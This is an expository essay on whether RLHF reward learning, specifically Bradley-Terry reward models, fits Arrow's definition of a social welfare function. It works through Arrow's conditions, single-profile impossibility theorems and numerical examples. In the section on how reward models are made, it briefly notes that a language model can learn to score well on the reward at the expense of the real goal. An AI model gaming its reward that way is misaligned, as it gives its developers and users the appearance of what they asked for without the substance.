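# Whether a trained reward model counts as an Arrovian social welfare function

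## What is a social welfare function in Arrow's sense, and what is a reward model?

The economist Kenneth Arrow first published his impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine several people's rankings into one, in 1950. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on many people's judgements of their answers, and concluded that no democratic way of combining those judgements can have all the properties one would want. This inference works only if reward learning, the step in RLHF that turns the judgements into scores, is the kind of rule the theorem covers. Not everyone accepts that it is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as implicit voting, yet calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for it.

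### Arrow's definition

Arrow's framework starts with a set X of alternatives that a group must choose among. In an election, these are the candidates. In welfare economics, Arrow's own field, they are whole states of society, including who holds which goods and how much each person works. When the framework is applied to RLHF, the alternatives are usually possible responses to one prompt.

There is also a finite number n of individuals, each with an ordering of X, which is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any alternatives x and y, the individual ranks x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both, in which case the two are tied. Transitive means that an individual who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z.

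A preference profile lists one ordering of all the alternatives for each individual. Three alternatives allow 13 orderings (six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied), so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles (Michael Morreau, *Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

A social welfare function is a rule that assigns one social ordering to every profile in its domain. If O(X) stands for the set of all orderings of X, and the domain contains every possible profile, the function has the form

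f : O(X)ⁿ → O(X)

with n individual orderings going in and one social ordering coming out. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the paper of 1950, defined it as a "process or rule" that gives a social ordering for each set of individual orderings.

A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ordering to each profile of individual preferences. Arrow fixed the alternatives and the individuals, then asked for a rule before anyone had found out what those individuals prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that if nobody knows anything about people's tastes in advance, the rule has to work for whatever they turn out to be. One of his conditions compares the rule's results at two different profiles, so a single social ordering isn't enough to check it.

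The economist Abram Bergson had earlier used "social welfare function" in a different sense, for a function that assigns each state of society a number, its social utility, which society then tries to maximize. Arrow described his own function as a method of choosing which function of Bergson's type will apply, although he added that one can formally read Bergson's, too, as a rule from individual orderings to a social one. He argued that the numbers are unnecessary because a ranking of the alternatives is enough for making choices.

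The input is also ordinal. A profile records only how each person ranks the alternatives, not how strongly they feel or how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Maskin, in *Kenneth Arrow’s Contributions to Social Choice Theory*, points out that this excludes, for example, having people grade every alternative from 1 to 5 and ranking the alternatives by their total grades. Arrow thought such information had no reliable empirical basis. The restriction matters because rules that use grades can avoid the theorem's conclusion.

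A social welfare function also differs from a social choice function, which picks a winner and leaves the rest unranked. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) mentions a similar impossibility theorem for social choice functions, but Arrow's theorem is about rankings.

### The theorem, and why its conditions clash

In the form that Maskin gives, the theorem has four conditions.

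- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a social ordering for every logically possible profile.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ordering puts x above y.
- Arrow's independence condition (in full, the independence of irrelevant alternatives): the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. Put in terms of profiles, if every individual ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, the two social orderings also agree about x and y.
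- Nondictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning no individual whose strict preferences always become the social ones, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function meets all four conditions when there are at least three alternatives and finitely many individuals. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all four.

The number of conditions varies between presentations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has five because it separately lists the requirement that the output be an ordering, which Arrow built into his definition of a social welfare function. Arrow's 1950 paper also has five, but in place of the Pareto condition he assumed that an alternative never falls in the social ranking because it rises in people's own rankings, and that no social preference holds regardless of what people want. He derived the Pareto condition from these two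 assumptions and independence.

The usual way into the difficulty is a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Three people rank three alternatives as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If each pair is put to a majority vote, persons 1 and 3 vote for A over B, persons 1 and 2 for B over C, and persons 2 and 3 for C over A. Each vote is two to one, and the result is a loop. Majority voting respects unanimity, treats each pair separately and has no dictator, but it fails to give an ordering for this profile, so it is not a social welfare function on an unrestricted domain. Maskin's practical objection to a loop is that it has no highest-ranked alternative, whereas an ordering lets society choose the highest-ranked alternative that is feasible.

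The problem extends beyond majority voting. Take any rule that always yields an ordering and meets the Pareto and independence conditions, and suppose that persons 1 and 2 prevail whenever they agree against person 3. In the profile above, they both prefer B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If it ranks A above C, person 1 prevails alone, since 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. If it ranks A level with or below C, then A is below B, and person 2 prevails alone, since 1 and 3 both prefer A to B. By independence, whichever person prevails alone on a pair also does so in every other profile where all three have the same preferences on that pair, wherever they rank the third alternative.

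Proofs along these lines start from the Pareto condition, under which the whole group prevails whenever it agrees. They show that whoever can prevail on one pair of alternatives can prevail on every pair. They also repeatedly split the winning group into a smaller winning group until one person is left, who is a dictator. The number of individuals must be finite so that the splitting ends. The domain need not be completely unrestricted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof needs preferences to vary freely over just three of the alternatives, which is enough for a profile like the one above to occur.

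Some rules meet all of the requirements but one. A dictatorship fails only the ban on dictators. A rule that returns the same strict ranking whatever people want fails only the Pareto condition. Majority voting fails only the requirement that the result always be an ordering. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that the Borda count, which ranks each alternative by its total of pairwise wins over all the others, fails only independence.

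Independence is the condition people most often misread, so the last case needs an example. Arrow considered an election with four candidates, x, y, z and w, and gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place on each ballot, which produces the same ranking as the Borda count. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, against 8 for z. If y drops out, x and z tie.

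Removing a candidate changes the set X, whereas independence compares two profiles over the same X, so this example does not quite violate the condition as stated above. Scholars have argued for decades about whether Arrow confused the two ideas. The example does violate the condition if y stays in the race and the first two voters move it to the bottom of their ballots, where the third voter already has it. In that case x still has 10 points, but z now has 10 too. The social ranking of x and z has changed because two voters moved y, even though no voter changed how they rank x against z.

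### How developers make a reward model

A reward model is a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, which is the step compared with voting. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to improve the language model, based on the reward model's ratings of its new responses.

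In that step, the language model generates two responses to a prompt, x, and an annotator marks the better one. The dataset stores the result as a triple of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In the basic version of the method, the annotator does not grade the responses or state how much better the chosen one is.

To get from such labels to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response i has a hidden positive strength, pᵢ, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a reward r, the chance of preferring response A to response B becomes

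P(A over B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one unit gives about 0.73. Only differences matter. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all these probabilities as they were.

Training then looks for the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable, the method that statisticians know as maximum likelihood. For each triple the loss is

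−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and the training algorithm makes its average over the dataset as small as it can. The loss is low when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and high when the order is wrong: with natural logarithms, a gap of one unit in the right direction costs 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.31.

The network that computes r is usually a language model with a small linear layer (a "head") added. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that predicts the next piece of text, whereas this head converts the network's internal representation at the end of the response into one number. The same weights process every prompt and response, so training on one comparison can change the scores of texts that no annotator saw. Lambert adds that developers commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

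From this point on, the annotators have no more input unless the developers collect new labels from them. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is at best a proxy for what people want, and a language model can learn to score well at the expense of the real goal, so developers usually add a penalty or other restraint.

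RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some reward models do not learn from preferences. An outcome reward model, for example, learns from labels that mark solutions as correct or incorrect, so it does not obviously combine anyone's rankings. The dispute about Arrow concerns Bradley-Terry reward models, which are the most common kind.

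The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a single strength and treats each label as a noisy sign of those strengths. When annotators disagree because they want different things, the model does not represent the two groups separately, and their disagreement moves the probability closer to one half. For this reason, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, say that RLHF implicitly combines diverse preferences into a single utility function, and they regard it as a form of voting in which the loss function determines how votes are counted.

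### Five annotators and three responses

A small case makes the comparison concrete. Take one prompt, three responses A, B and C, and five annotators with these rankings:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

Three of the five prefer A to B, three of the five prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C.

In Arrow's terms, this is one of the 13⁵ = 371,293 profiles that a social welfare function for five people and three alternatives must handle if its domain is unrestricted. The Pareto condition requires B to rank above C. This leaves five of the 13 possible orderings, since A can still go above B, level with B, between B and C, level with C, or below C. Majority voting would rank A over B over C, without any cycle. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking, but this does not make any of them a dictator, because a dictator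 must prevail at every profile in the domain.

A reward model is trained on labels from the same five people. If each person compares each pair once, there are fifteen labels. The pooled win rate of one response over another is the share of that pair's labels in which the first response is preferred, regardless of who gave them. Here it is 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for A over C, and 1 for B over C.

If the fifteen labels concerned only A and B, the average loss would be lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability equaled the pooled win rate, which happens when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Fitting only the labels on A and C would give A the same lead over C. The annotators are unanimous on B and C, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, however large the gap becomes.

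But these three gaps depend on one another, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If A led both by 0.41, B and C would be level, although every annotator prefers B. So no set of three rewards fits all three pairs perfectly, and the training algorithm has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another. An and colleagues hold that the way Bradley-Terry makes this trade corresponds to the Borda count.

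Whether reward learning amounts to a social welfare function depends on how closely it matches Arrow's definition. Arrow's function is a rule, while RLHF contains both a trained network and the procedure that produces it, so the comparison must specify which of the two it concerns. The output must be a complete and transitive ranking of a fixed set of alternatives. The input must be one full ordering from each individual, but in practice annotators label only some pairs. The rule must also be single-valued, meaning that the same individual orderings always produce the same social ordering. If reward learning meets these requirements, or comes close enough, one can ask which of the four conditions of Arrow's theorem it satisfies.

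## Is the candidate the trained reward model or the procedure that trains it?

A reward model and a social welfare function differ both in what goes in and in what comes out. Arrow's function turns a profile into an ordering, whereas a reward model has the form

prompts × responses → ℝ

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) distinguishes its reward function, which maps alternatives to numbers, from its social choice function, which maps a collection of individual orderings to a winner. A trained network has no input for rankings, so nobody can feed it five annotators' rankings and read off what the group prefers.

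A trained model is therefore at most one output of a social welfare function, as an election result is one output of a voting rule. In the earlier example of five annotators, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2. If training can give each response any score and uses all fifteen labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when B's reward is about 0.31 above A's and C's is about 1.24 below A's. For this prompt, the trained model amounts to three numbers, which rank the responses B, A, C.

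The Borda count also gives B, A, C here, and so does a rule that returns B, A, C whatever people prefer. These two rules fail different conditions of Arrow's, so the conditions must describe something other than the three numbers, which either rule could have produced.

### Four candidates

There are at least four things that someone might mean by calling reward learning a social welfare function.

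| Candidate | What goes in | What comes out | Does it have Arrow's form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A prompt and a response | A number | No |
| The ordering it induces | Nothing, since it is already a ranking | Nothing further | No, but it could be one value of such a function |
| The map from dataset to model | Annotators' labels | A reward model, and through it an ordering | Nearly, with labels in place of orderings |
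| The map from population to model | Everyone's preferences | A reward model, and through it an ordering | Yes, if the preferences are orderings and the result is always the same |

A trained reward model orders responses by their reward, with higher rewards ranked first. This ordering has the right type to be a social ordering, at least for a fixed prompt and a fixed list of responses. But it isn't a rule for turning people's preferences into a social ordering, because it stays the same whatever anyone prefers.

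Developers actually run the procedure that maps a dataset to a reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines a voting rule of this kind, which takes n sets of pairwise comparisons, one for each voter, and returns the reward function with the lowest total loss. An ordinary preference dataset does not record who gave which label, but this does not change the result under the basic Bradley-Terry loss, which averages over labels without using annotators' identities.

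The map from population to model is an idealization in which developers can ask every member of a population about every pair of responses, as often as they like. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adopts this setting because sparse comparison data and the network's need to generalize across prompts would otherwise obscure how preferences are aggregated. An and colleagues likewise state their results for "population optima", the rewards that would minimize the loss over the whole distribution of comparisons. This idealization allows the input to be a real preference profile, but no developer ever computes such an optimum, so a theorem about it applies to an actual training run only as far as the run approximates it.

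The reward model and the procedure that trains it belong to one chain. A population's preferences lead to labels, the labels lead to a reward model, and the reward model ranks responses. Arrow's theorem could apply only to the whole chain or to the part that starts with the labels.

A reward model can also be an input to a social welfare function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes low-rank reward modeling, which uses labels tagged with annotators' identities to learn a separate reward function for each annotator. Each function is a weighted combination of a few shared components. A personal reward function induces an individual ordering, so a set of them could supply the profile that a social welfare function needs. It would be odd to call the same kind of object the rule in one system and an input to the rule in another.

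Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose a version of RLHF in which the social welfare function is separate from the reward model. Several people rank the responses to a prompt, an explicit social welfare function combines their rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the combined ranking. A second version first trains a model to predict individual ratings, then combines the predicted ratings with a function that uses their numerical size, so it falls outside Arrow's ordinal framework.

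According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), nobody writes down a rule F for combining the competing preferences in ordinary RLHF, and fitting the reward model to the labels combines them instead.

### Where the literature puts the rule

Mishra's argument in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* starts from preferences that are already complete. The alternatives are trajectory segments, which are sequences of prompts and answers. Each annotator has a private reward function and prefers the segment with the higher total reward under that function, so each annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of all the segments. Mishra collects these rankings into a profile and posits an aggregation function that turns the profile into a collective preference.

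With this set-up Arrow's theorem applies almost immediately, because the function is defined to have the type the theorem requires. But the formal model includes only individuals' rewards. Mishra never analyzes how developers fit one shared reward model to the labels, so the loss function and the dataset play no part in his argument. In his example, groups of 30%, 45% and 25% of annotators each rank a different trajectory first, and two ways of counting votes, neither of which involves training, select different winners.

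Mishra shows that if developers put a voting rule over complete rankings into RLHF, that rule could not meet all of Arrow's conditions. To reach a conclusion about RLHF as developers practice it, he would also need the premise that reward learning is such a rule. One of his policy proposals has the same gap. He wants developers to state their voting rule in each model's documentation, but in ordinary reward learning they have no separate rule to state. The nearest equivalent would be an account of the whole training procedure, including whom they asked, which responses they showed and which loss they used.

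Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, look at the fitting more closely but give the name "voting rule" to its result. They represent each prompt-response pair as a point a in a d-dimensional space of text features. Each voter i has a vector of weights θᵢ, drawn from some population, and values the text at ⟨θᵢ, a⟩, the weighted sum of its features. A "preference modeling voting rule" is then a function

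f : ℝᵈ → ℝ

that gives each alternative a score representing the population's assessment of it. Dai and Fleisig acknowledge that one can read this definition as simply describing a reward model. That seems the right reading, since the voters' preferences are not among the function's inputs.

Their definition picks out the trained model, but at least one of the conditions they propose presupposes the procedure that trains it. Their unanimity condition requires that if every voter values a above a′ by more than some margin, f must score a above a′ by more than that margin too. One can check this for a single scoring function and a given population. Their consistency condition, however, compares f's scores for subgroups of voters with its scores for all of them, and they write the group as a subscript on f. This makes f a family of scoring functions, one for each group, which is the map from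 population to model.

Dai and Fleisig also tabulate how reward learning differs from voting:

| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite | Samples from a structured but infinite space |
| Input | Fixed voters, who often rank everything | Evaluators, not always representative, who compare some pairs |
| Goal of the process | One winner, or the top few | A score for any alternative, including unseen ones |
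| Evaluation | Formal conditions, or the utility lost by choosing the wrong winner | Accuracy on new text, or the performance of a language model trained on the scores |

The first two rows bear directly on Arrow's definition because they raise doubts about the set X and the profile. The third overstates the gap, because Arrow's function gives a full ranking, and a reward model is closer to a full ranking than to a single winner. It also treats the reward function as the output of a process, which fits the map from dataset to model better than their own definition does. The fourth row is about how researchers judge a method, but a procedure could have exactly Arrow's form even if its users cared only about accuracy on new text.

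Dai and Fleisig adapt unanimity, consistency and Condorcet consistency to reward learning, but not Arrow's independence condition, so they do not test whether Arrow's theorem applies there. They warn against concluding from the theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. In their view, the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model to data from people who differ amounts to combining their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. On this view, the procedure that maps the dataset to the model aggregates preferences, whether or not the developers intended it to.

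Ge and colleagues (2024) explicitly define a map from voters' rankings to a single ranking. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes their set-up, each voter has a private vector of weights, and the ranking it induces is the voter's ballot. The aggregator takes comparisons sampled from these rankings and returns a single vector, which also ranks the candidates. This rule has the form of an Arrovian social welfare function. Their theorems, which cover rewards restricted to a linear function of given features, are about the rule rather than any one vector it produces.

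*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says that the training procedure performs an implicit social choice by compressing differing judgments into a single model. This is again the map from dataset to model, yet the survey calls Arrow-style results suggestive but not dispositive. The difference of type cannot be its reason. Its two reasons are that a language model's outputs form a vast structured space, whereas an election has separate candidates, and that the model changes while developers are still collecting data. (The survey attributes both to Dai and Fleisig, although their table contains only the first.) Both reasons concern the set of alternatives, so they leave open whether the theorem binds a training procedure that developers apply to a fixed list of responses.

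In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes that a reward model fitted to several annotators' comparisons "is a preference aggregation rule", and that the usual Bradley-Terry fit violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Taken literally, the first claim confuses the rule with its output. But he supports the second claim with a fact about the fitting procedure, which is that how the fitted model ranks two responses depends on the other comparisons in the dataset. Replacing "a reward model" with "fitting a reward model" in the first claim would correct it.

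That still leaves a gap between comparisons and the individual rankings in the theorem Garrido-Merchán cites. Elsewhere in the monograph, he distinguishes definitional identities, exact reductions that a theorem supports, and structural analogies that hold only under further assumptions. By that standard, he has so far given an analogy between reward learning and Arrow's function, because he does not show that the annotators' labels contain the information in a preference profile.

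Treating reward learning as statistical estimation is compatible with treating it as voting, as far as Arrow's definition goes, because an estimator is also a rule that turns data into a result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes estimation as the usual reading and argues that it hides a choice about how to reconcile conflicting labels. The two readings differ over which conditions are desirable. If the annotators share one true ranking and disagree only because of mistakes, comparisons of A with C and of B with C are useful evidence about A and B, but a procedure that satisfies independence must ignore that evidence. If the annotators want different things, there is no shared ranking to estimate, and the case for pooling the evidence is weaker.

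### One training run and one profile

Developers usually run the training procedure on one set of labels from one set of annotators. Arrow's independence condition compares the results at two profiles. A critic could therefore say that, even if the procedure is the right candidate, the theorem doesn't apply because there is only one profile.

Peter Fishburn's distinction between intraprofile and interprofile conditions makes this objection more precise. The Pareto condition is intraprofile because one can check it at each profile separately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) states it as a property of a reward function on a given profile, requiring that a have a higher reward than b whenever every voter ranks a above b. Independence is interprofile, so it cannot be stated as a property of a reward function on a single profile.

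In the five-annotator example, the trained model ranked the responses B, A, C. This is an ordering, and it respects the annotators' unanimous preference for B over C. It puts B above A, against the preference of annotators 1, 2 and 3, and A above C, against the preference of annotators 4 and 5, so no annotator gets their way on every pair. If this profile is the entire domain, independence is vacuous and every remaining condition holds, so Arrow's impossibility does not arise.

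Economists had the same argument over welfare economics. Abram Bergson introduced a social welfare function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson clarified it in 1947. The Bergson-Samuelson function ranks states of society for people with given tastes. *The death of welfare economics* (Igersheim, 2019) reports that Arrow maintained from the start that his theorem had devastating consequences for this function, though he later seemed to soften his position.

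The British economist Ian Little replied in 1952 that Arrow's theorem did not apply to a Bergson function, because such a function concerns a single profile. Samuelson became the most forceful advocate of this defense. In 1967, using a case with three people and three alternatives, he wrote that Bergson needs only one of the 2,197 possible profiles: "It could be any one, but it is only one." *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) reconstructs the controversy that followed. If Samuelson was right, a developer who trains one model on one group of annotators can use the same defense.

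### Impossibility with a single profile

Several social choice theorists responded by proving impossibility theorems that need only one profile. Parks published one in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences* (1976), and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently found another that year. Robert Pollak gave a cleaner version in 1979, and Kevin Roberts compared the single-profile and multi-profile approaches in 1980.

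With a single profile, these theorems need a substitute for independence, and the substitute is neutrality. Neutrality says that if everyone's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w, society must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. Independence holds the pair fixed and changes the profile, whereas neutrality holds the profile fixed and changes the pair. (In voting theory, "neutrality" often means only that a rule treats alternatives alike whatever their names. The Borda count is neutral in that weaker sense.)

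The theorems also require people to disagree in enough different ways. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a version for two people that requires only that there be three alternatives where both people prefer the first to the second but disagree about how each of these compares with the third. Annotators 1 and 4 from the example meet this requirement. Annotator 1 ranks the responses A, B, C, and annotator 4 ranks them B, C, A, so both prefer B to C but disagree about how A compares with B and with C.

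In this small case the proof takes only a few steps:

- By the Pareto condition, B goes above C.
- Annotator 1 prefers A to B and A to C, while annotator 4 prefers B to A and C to A. The two disagreements have the same pattern, so neutrality requires A to be above both B and C, below both, or level with both.
- A cannot be level with both, because B is above C.
- If A is above both, the social ordering is A, B, C, which is annotator 1's. If A is below both, it is B, C, A, which is annotator 4's.

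One of the two annotators therefore gets their way on every pair. Feldman and Serrano's theorem covers any number of alternatives, because under neutrality the person who prevails in one disagreement prevails in all of them. Their proof uses a stronger Pareto condition than Arrow's: society prefers x to y if at least one person strictly prefers x and nobody prefers y.

The single-profile theorem does not apply to the reward model in this example. If annotators 1 and 4 each label every pair once and training can again set the scores freely, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with B about 0.76 above A and A about 0.76 above C. The resulting ranking, B, A, C, follows annotator 4 on A against B and annotator 1 on A against C, although in both cases annotator 1 prefers A and annotator 4 prefers the other response. The fitted model meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but it breaks neutrality,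 because B gets credit for beating C and A gets no such credit. Any rule that uses information beyond the pair being compared can avoid the theorem's conclusion in the same way.

With more than two people the theorem also needs more disagreement. Feldman and Serrano describe three people with these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
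| 2 | c | a | b | d |
| 3 | a | c | d | b |

Majority voting gives the ordering a, c, b, d. It respects unanimity and neutrality, and no one person's preferences match the result on every pair, so no impossibility arises.

Pollak's diversity condition rules out such cases. It requires that, for every possible profile over three alternatives, the actual profile contain three alternatives over which people have exactly those preferences. Five people can have 371,293 different profiles over three alternatives, and each ordered choice of three responses reproduces only one of them, so at least 73 responses are needed. For forty people, the minimum is about 700 trillion.

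There are far more than three possible texts, so the number of alternatives is no obstacle in principle. But people must actually hold the required preferences, and annotators who work from the same instructions may agree with one another too often for that. In basic RLHF, developers also collect labels on only two responses to each prompt, fewer than the three needed.

Being a dictator also means less with a single profile. If a rule ranked the responses A, B, C, as majority voting among the five annotators would, annotators 1, 2 and 3 would each count as dictators just because they are a majority who agree. Feldman and Serrano point out that even a person who is indifferent among all the alternatives is a dictator, because that person has no strict preference for society to go against.

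Samuelson's 1977 reply concentrated on neutrality, which he considered gratuitous and close to assuming the conclusion. In his example, two people each want as many of 100 chocolates as possible, and the first person has all of them. Suppose an observer with a modest preference for sharing judges it better to move one chocolate to the second person. The first person opposes this transfer and the second favors it. They take the same sides on every further transfer, so neutrality requires the observer to prefer each one, until the second person has all 100.

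Feldman and Serrano do not consider this decisive. Society could treat the first two distributions as equally good, in which case neutrality makes all of them equally good. They also note that majority voting is neutral, so anyone who finds neutrality absurd has to explain why such a common method is acceptable.

Samuelson's argument is the stronger one for language models. Suppose three of five annotators prefer a chatty answer to a terse one, and the same three prefer an answer that reveals a stranger's address to one that withholds it. Neutrality requires the three to win on both pairs or lose on both. A developer could reasonably want the majority to decide about tone but not about the address. The single-profile theorems are valid, but they assume neutrality, which the fitted scores above do not satisfy and which developers have little reason to impose.

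### Whether retraining supplies the other profiles

Samuelson's critics also answered him without using these theorems. Amartya Sen pointed out that Samuelson allowed the single profile to be any profile. A method that yields a social ordering for whichever profile occurs is defined on all of them, so Samuelson had in effect combined an unrestricted domain with a refusal to impose any interprofile condition. Arrow replied similarly in 1983 that the real issue was whether the social orderings of different societies should be consistent with one another in some way.

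Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the argument about the number of profiles was a distraction. But they conclude that Arrow's theorem does not undermine welfare economics, because a defender of the Bergson-Samuelson function can refuse to let the ordering for one profile constrain the ordering for another. They also find Samuelson inconsistent, because he praised Arrow's independence condition while rejecting neutrality.

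Sen's point carries over easily to reward learning. Once developers have settled on a loss, an architecture and an optimization method, their code assigns a model to any set of labels the annotators might provide, including sets that nobody will ever collect. An electoral law likewise assigns a winner to ballots that nobody has cast, even if the country holds only one election. The training procedure is therefore a function even if the developers use it to train only one model.

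The other half of Samuelson's defense is weaker for reward models than it was in economics. An economist who draws up a Bergson function can make fresh ethical judgments for each society, so the rankings for two societies need not be related. A developer who applies the same code to two datasets has already fixed how the results are related, so whether they satisfy independence is a question of fact. One can still deny that independence is worth having, but that is an objection to the condition and does not affect the theorem.

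This reply assumes that the developers do not change the procedure in response to the labels. But they may inspect the labels and then filter them, rewrite the annotators' instructions or try another loss function. If so, the rule includes the developers' reactions, and it may be impossible to say what they would have done with different labels. Samuelson's position is most plausible here, because no settled rule connects one profile with another.

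Retraining is still useful as a test. Suppose annotator 4 changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, and the other four keep their rankings. B previously scored 0.31 above A, but when the developers refit the scores to the new labels, A and B tie, with C about 2.20 below them. The social ranking of A and B has changed although no annotator's preference between them has, so this idealized procedure violates independence. Replacing annotator 4 with a new person who ranks the responses B, A, C would have the same effect, because the loss doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. The developers could also edit the labels and rerun the code without hiring anyone.

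Two training runs are enough to expose a violation of independence, and one is enough for a violation of the Pareto condition. It is harder to show through runs that a procedure satisfies a condition. With five annotators and three responses, confirming independence by experiment would mean considering all 371,293 profiles, so in practice the evidence has to come from a proof about the procedure.

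The test works only if nothing but the annotators' preferences changes. The prompts, responses, number of annotators, loss and any random choices made in training must stay the same. Ordinary retraining rarely meets this condition. Developers often collect new labels on responses from a newer language model, which changes the set of alternatives along with the profile. If the second reward model then ranks two old responses differently, the cause may be the new annotators' preferences or the new responses.

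## Do prompt-dependent scores over unlimited text make up a social ordering?

The training procedure counts as a social welfare function only if its result ranks a fixed set of alternatives completely and transitively. A reward model's scores provide such a ranking for any one prompt. It is less clear what the scores mean across prompts, and whether Arrow's theorem still applies when the alternatives are all the texts someone could write.

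### Scores for a single prompt

For a fixed prompt x, let r(x, y) be a real number for every response y, and let y rank at least as high as z whenever r(x, y) ≥ r(x, z).

- This ranking is complete, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
- It is also transitive, because if r(x, y) ≥ r(x, z) and r(x, z) ≥ r(x, w), then r(x, y) ≥ r(x, w).

The proof uses no facts about the annotators. A network with random weights would also produce an ordering, as would a reward model fitted to the preferences of people whose majority preferences form a cycle.

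In the earlier Condorcet cycle, two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these win rates exactly, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. No three scores can do this, because their differences around the cycle must sum to zero, and these sum to about 2.08. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that scores can match a set of log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. In this example, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the scores turn the cycle into a three-way tie, which is an ordering.

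Majority voting fails Arrow's definition because it can produce a loop. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot, although a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer still could. The reward model's ranking is transitive because its scores are real numbers, so the transitivity is no evidence that the annotators have a coherent collective preference. An exact fit to the annotators' choices isn't evidence of considered preferences either. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a habit of favoring familiar formats or concise answers, even where the habit reverses the ranking that annotators would reach if they paid attention.

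Computers store rewards with limited precision, and a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values. A long enough list of responses must therefore contain ties, which Arrow's orderings allow.

### Responses to different prompts

In the standard method, as Lambert describes it, every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the developers add a number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt if they like. The probability of preferring A to B becomes

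σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

which is what it was before. Every label is as probable as before, so the labels cannot favor one choice of c over another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this invariance, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) draws the consequence that preference data do not identify the reward. With a thousand prompts, there are a thousand free constants.

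Here is a case with two prompts, one asking for a recipe and the other for a contract:

| Response | Reward | Reward after adding 1 to the contract prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recipe | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Vague recipe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear contract | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Vague contract | −0.3 | 0.7 |

In both columns, the chance of preferring the clear recipe to the vague one is 0.69, and the chance of preferring the clear contract to the vague one is 0.77. But the clear recipe has the highest reward in the first column, and the clear contract has the highest in the second. The vague contract also moves from below the vague recipe to above it.

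A trained network gives each of the four responses a number, so it ranks recipes against contracts. Since the labels don't determine that ranking, it must come from something else, such as the network's initial weights or the way training on one prompt affects scores on another.

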